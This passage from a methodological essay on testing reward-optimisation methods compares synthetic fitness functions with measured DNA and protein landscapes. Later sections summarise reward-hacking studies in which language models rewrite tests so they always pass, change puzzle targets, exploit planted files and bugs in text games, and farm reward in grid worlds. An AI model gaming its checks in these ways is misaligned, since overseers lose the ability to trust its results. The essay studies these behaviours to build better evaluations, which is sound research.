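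DNA provides many more examples. A transcription factor is a protein that binds to short stretches of DNA and turns genes on or off, and laboratories have measured how strongly many of these proteins bind to each of the 65,536 sequences of eight DNA letters. *On the incongruence of genotype-phenotype and fitness landscapes* reports that the functions for 1,137 of these proteins have few peaks and little or no reciprocal sign epistasis (the kind of interaction that blocks routes in GB1). *Mutation bias interacts with composition bias to influence adaptive evolution* reports that single-letter improvements can usually reach those peaks. Both papers describe only strongly bound sequences, because weak binding scores aren't reproducible enough, so the rest of each function might be rougher.

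Another laboratory measurement gives the opposite result. *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape* examined 17,765 variants of the DNA site bound by the bacterial protein TetR and found 2,092 peaks, or 12% of the variants. That is about three times the rate in a random table of eight-letter DNA sequences, where each sequence has 24 neighbours and is a peak with probability 1/25, or 4%. Missing data probably explains part of the excess. Since 17,765 isn't a power of four, the list can't include every variant of the site, and a variant with only seven measured neighbours would be a peak 12.5% of the time even if the scores were random. Measurement noise also adds false peaks. Comparing peak counts therefore requires complete data, or a synthetic function with the same entries deleted and similar noise added.

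| Natural function | Structure | Nearest synthetic function |
|---|---|---|
| DNA binding, 1,137 proteins | Few peaks, little sign epistasis among strong binders | Plain sum, or NK function with small K |
| GB1, four positions | Blocked direct routes, rare and distant best variants | Pairwise interactions, or NK function with moderate K |
| TetR binding site | Many peaks, most of them low | NK function with large K, plus noise |

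The matches in the last column are rough, but the natural functions differ so much that no single synthetic function could represent them all. None of the natural functions is known to have the rare severe defect of the ten-bit example, and text quality may well be unlike any of them.

### Rankings on measured functions

Researchers already compare optimisation methods on the DNA data. *Design-Bench* (2022) uses one protein, SIX6, and trains each method on only the worse half of the sequences, so a method succeeds by finding sequences better than any in its training data. It reports 65,792 sequences, although only 65,536 eight-letter sequences exist. The data probably lists 256 sequences twice, because that is how many read the same on both strands of DNA. Every other sequence has a partner on the opposite strand with the same score. A test that hides random sequences from a reward model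 should also hide their partners, or the training data will contain the answers.

On such a task, the choice of summary statistic can matter as much as the choice of method. *Improved Off-policy Reinforcement Learning in Biological Sequence Design* (2024) ran nine methods on DNA sequences of eight letters. After ten rounds, their best scores all fell between 0.944 and 0.995, while their average scores ranged from 0.725 to 0.972. The rank correlation between the two scores is about 0.4, and one method came eighth by best score but second by average. Someone looking for one good molecule should care about the best score, but an alignment researcher usually wants the average, since users see whatever the policy produces.

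Rankings can also change between closely related tasks. In *Diffusion Large Language Models for Black-Box Optimization*, Grad-EI has a higher median score than Grad-mean on eight-letter DNA (0.451 against 0.439) but a lower one on ten-letter DNA (0.450 against 0.477). So a single natural function is no better than a single synthetic one for ranking methods. *Derivative free optimization via repeated classification* (2018) treats 201 binding experiments as 201 optimisation problems. With that many problems, a researcher can report how often one method beats another, and then check whether a family of NK functions gives a similar frequency.

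### Sweeping the structure

Before looking for natural data, an experimenter can test how fragile a ranking is by changing one property of the synthetic setting at a time. One example is the comparison between best-of-4 and the tilted optimum on the ten-bit strings. True quality stays fixed at m/4 − h, and the proxy is m/4 + bh, where b is the number of points the proxy adds for the defect. At b = −1, the proxy equals true quality. In each row, the tilted optimum has the same KL divergence as best-of-4, about 0.58 nats.

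| Points for the defect (b) | Quality, best-of-4 | Quality, tilted optimum |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.746 | 0.758 |
| 0 | 0.733 | 0.746 |
| 0.125 | 0.724 | 0.734 |
| 0.25 | 0.714 | 0.710 |
| 0.5 | 0.692 | 0.626 |

The ranking reverses at b ≈ 0.19. A researcher who tested only the correct proxy would recommend the tilted optimum, and one who tested only b = 0.5 would recommend best-of-4 by a wide margin. The whole sweep supports a conditional claim that the tilted optimum is better unless the proxy rewards a rare defect more than about three quarters as much as a merit. Someone could check that condition on a real reward model.

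Other properties to sweep include the strength of interactions (K in an NK function), the share of good outputs under the base policy, the length of the outputs and the number of labels. If the ranking stays the same across all of these sweeps, natural quality could reverse it only by differing from the synthetic functions in some other way. If the ranking reverses at some point, the next step is to find out which side of that point real models are on.

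### Matching what can be measured

For a language model, researchers can roughly estimate several of the properties that matter in small experiments. Some of these estimates require a gold model or a few hundred careful human judgements.

| Property | How to estimate it | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Share of good outputs under the base policy | Rate or verify a sample | Value of best-of-n and fresh samples |
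| Spread of scores on the policy's outputs | Score several outputs per prompt | Speed of reinforcement learning |
| Mean squared error of the proxy | Compare it with careful judgements | Eventual loss from using the proxy |
| Proxy accuracy on unfamiliar outputs | Judge outputs from late in training | Point at which quality starts to fall |
| Size of the largest errors | Examine the highest-scoring samples | Whether a KL penalty limits the damage |

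*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) supports the third row by proving that the gap between optimising the true reward and optimising a proxy depends on the proxy's mean squared error and on 1/β. It also shows how to estimate the largest reward gain available at each KL divergence from the base model's samples alone. An experimenter could compute this curve for a language model with a gold reward, then adjust the synthetic function until its curve looks similar.

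For the fourth row, Dai and colleagues found that in three PPO runs, their proxy agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of pairs when the policy's outputs used only tokens that were plausible in the training data, but on 58% to 62% when they didn't. A synthetic supervisor that is equally accurate everywhere would not reproduce this drop. For the last row, Kwa and colleagues' measurements suggest that light-tailed errors are a reasonable default.

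A synthetic test can match real data on a few averages and still behave differently, since even proxies with equal correlations can lead to different outcomes. A fit is also only as good as the sample used, so theorem graphs fitted to a library of finished proofs are limited by what that library contains.

### Real language models on tasks with known answers

Some test settings are more complex than a list of 1,024 strings but simpler than a chatbot. Real pretrained models produce text or code in them, and a program still computes the true reward exactly. Tajwar and colleagues followed this idea in their three levels of tests for preference training. Newer environments use the same approach for reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task.

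*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns an arithmetic puzzle into a small coding task. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target and write its expression in one file. A second file contains the test, and the model can edit both. The proxy reward depends on whether the test passes, and the true reward depends on whether the expression solves the puzzle.

Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, o4-mini, keeping every solution that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were cheats, although nobody had asked for any. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B cheated in more than 96% of its final answers, while Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever did. So some models can learn to cheat from a far smaller share of cheating examples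 than the 30% used in the experiment with twelve-digit answers. In a separate test with 2,000 examples and three small models, raising the share of cheats from 5% to 10% or 20% made cheating appear sooner.

The form of cheating wasn't entirely predictable either. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen o4-mini's solutions, rewrote the test so that it always passed. A smaller model trained with reinforcement learning alone changed the target number to match an expression it could compute.

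Khalifa and colleagues also tested whether the cheating spread to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. They showed the models a few of the test cases and used a language model as a monitor to identify solutions that just reproduced the expected answers. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share of cheats rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. This is good evidence that the small task captures something more general, but the monitor's agreement with human labels was only moderate to substantial. Because the rate counts only passing solutions, it would also rise if training made the model worse at solving problems honestly.

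Several remedies tested on Qwen2.5-7B all kept cheating below 20% on the puzzle, but they had very different effects on real performance. Removing cheats from the fine-tuning data gave the highest true reward, about 0.78. Penalising cheats during reinforcement learning let true reward recover and keep improving. A strict instruction not to modify the tests reduced true reward to zero. As the penalty increased, cheating also fell on HumanEval, from 38% to 15%, so that remedy has passed one test of transfer, but the ranking of the remedies has not been shown to transfer.

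Damani and colleagues used the same puzzle to test a KL penalty. With β at 0, 0.001 and 0.01, the model cheated more than 96% of the time. They conclude that KL is a poor way to preserve good behaviour, because a cheating answer can share most of its tokens with an honest one. But these penalties were very weak. If the starting model cheated in 10% of its answers, as its training examples did, cheating every time would add only 2.3 nats of KL, which at β = 0.01 reduces the reward by 0.023 points. We can therefore infer little from this experiment about the effect of a β of 0.5. On stories, the same small penalties partly preserved human style but lowered the win rate.

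Their own method adds a second network, which learns to tell the model's outputs from the demonstrations. The reward is the verifier's score multiplied by this network's estimate of how likely the output is to be a demonstration. Cheating fell to 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Adding the two scores instead of multiplying them made results much worse on the puzzle but made almost no difference on a bug-fixing task with human-written patches. Someone who had tested this choice only on the puzzle would have overestimated how much it matters for bug fixing.

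In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted exploits in text games. While playing, the model can browse a mock file system that contains, for example, the solution to a word puzzle or source code with a useful bug. A program records whether the model uses an exploit. Across 12 models, average exploitation rates ranged from 8.5% to 28.5%, and rates were generally higher in harder games. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced the rate but not to zero.

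Roth and colleagues conclude that a model's behaviour with one exploit doesn't predict its behaviour with another. Their published rates support this, since the rank correlation between using hidden solutions and using bugs is only about 0.1 across the 12 models. Each bug rate comes from only about 25 runs, so noise must have lowered the correlation somewhat. Still, if two exploits in the same collection of games give unrelated rankings, a ranking from a single planted defect deserves little trust.

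In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) had language models move through small grids drawn in text. The program tracks an observed reward, which the model receives, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designer wanted. In a boat race, for instance, a model can collect observed reward by stepping back and forth over one tile instead of completing laps. Before training, small Qwen models scored badly on both measures. Reinforcement learning raised the observed reward and opened a gap between it and the hidden reward, because the models settled on a rewarding shortcut before they tried the safe route. Finer credit for individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration and a bonus for randomness didn't help. Early steps could also decide the outcome in the 27-sequence experiment.

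Çağatan and Zhao say that the gap between observed and hidden reward persists at every scale they tried, up to 14 billion parameters. But in the game with the clearest gap, the hidden reward rose from near zero in the smallest models to about 25 in the largest, against an observed reward of about 40, and the largest run hadn't finished. Larger models may do better. In a game about accepting shutdown, one model earned a high hidden score by walking into the interruption tile, which it had mistaken for an item to collect. The researchers could tell from the exact score that the behaviour was safe in that game, but they had to read the model's reasoning to learn that it was an accident. They did not test whether their findings transfer to agents that use tools.

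### Deciding in advance what counts as failure

With so many settings and summaries, a researcher can nearly always find some agreement afterwards, so it is better to write down the prediction, the measure and the conditions for failure before running the larger test. For the sweep above, the prediction might be that best-of-n will have a higher true reward than KL-penalised reinforcement learning on Countdown-Code at equal divergence, provided that the proxy overrates cheating. The prediction fails if reinforcement learning does better by more than two standard errors over at least five seeds. A smaller difference in either direction is inconclusive and shouldn't count as a success.

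When the prediction is a full ranking, the test needs enough methods that a match is unlikely to happen by chance. A random ordering of three methods has a one-in-six chance of matching the predicted one. With five methods, a rank correlation of 0.9 or more happens by chance about 4% of the time (5 of the 120 possible orderings), so five is a sensible minimum. Each method should also get the same amount of tuning in every setting. Otherwise the comparison may only reflect which method's hyperparameters happened to carry over.

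It helps to specify which part of the result should transfer. The size of a gain on ten-bit strings almost certainly won't transfer. The ranking of two methods might, and so might the direction of an effect, such as more cheating when examples of cheating are more common. If only the direction transfers, the synthetic test was useful for explaining a mechanism but not for choosing a method.

### A filter, or a reward for fitting toys

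Small exact tests are useful partly because even a small counterexample refutes a general claim. Shi and colleagues' three-output example proves that DPO doesn't always find the best policy in its class, and no result on a large model can change that. Small tests also give a method favorable conditions, including noiseless scores and enough computation. If the method still fails, it makes little sense to spend money on a larger run until someone understands why. Chen and colleagues similarly recommend the easier Ehrlich functions for debugging.

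But a filter can reject good methods. Damani and colleagues' second network needs demonstrations with a recognisable style, and random bit strings don't have one. A method that relies on a pretrained model's knowledge would look useless on a function unrelated to the model's pretraining data. Failure on a small test therefore counts against a method only if the test contains what the method needs.

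A stronger objection is that these tests reward methods fitted to toy problems. On the eight-letter DNA task, the best scores of all nine methods are already close to the maximum, so a new method can set a record by gaining a few thousandths. Researchers also tune their settings on the same functions they use to report results. Testing on new random functions solves part of this problem, and generators such as Ehrlich and NK can supply any number of them, whereas there is only one GB1. But a method can still exploit a regularity in the generator, such as the fact that repeated tokens are safe in Ehrlich functions. A stricter test would tune the method on one family, such as NK functions, and report its results on another that its designers had never used.
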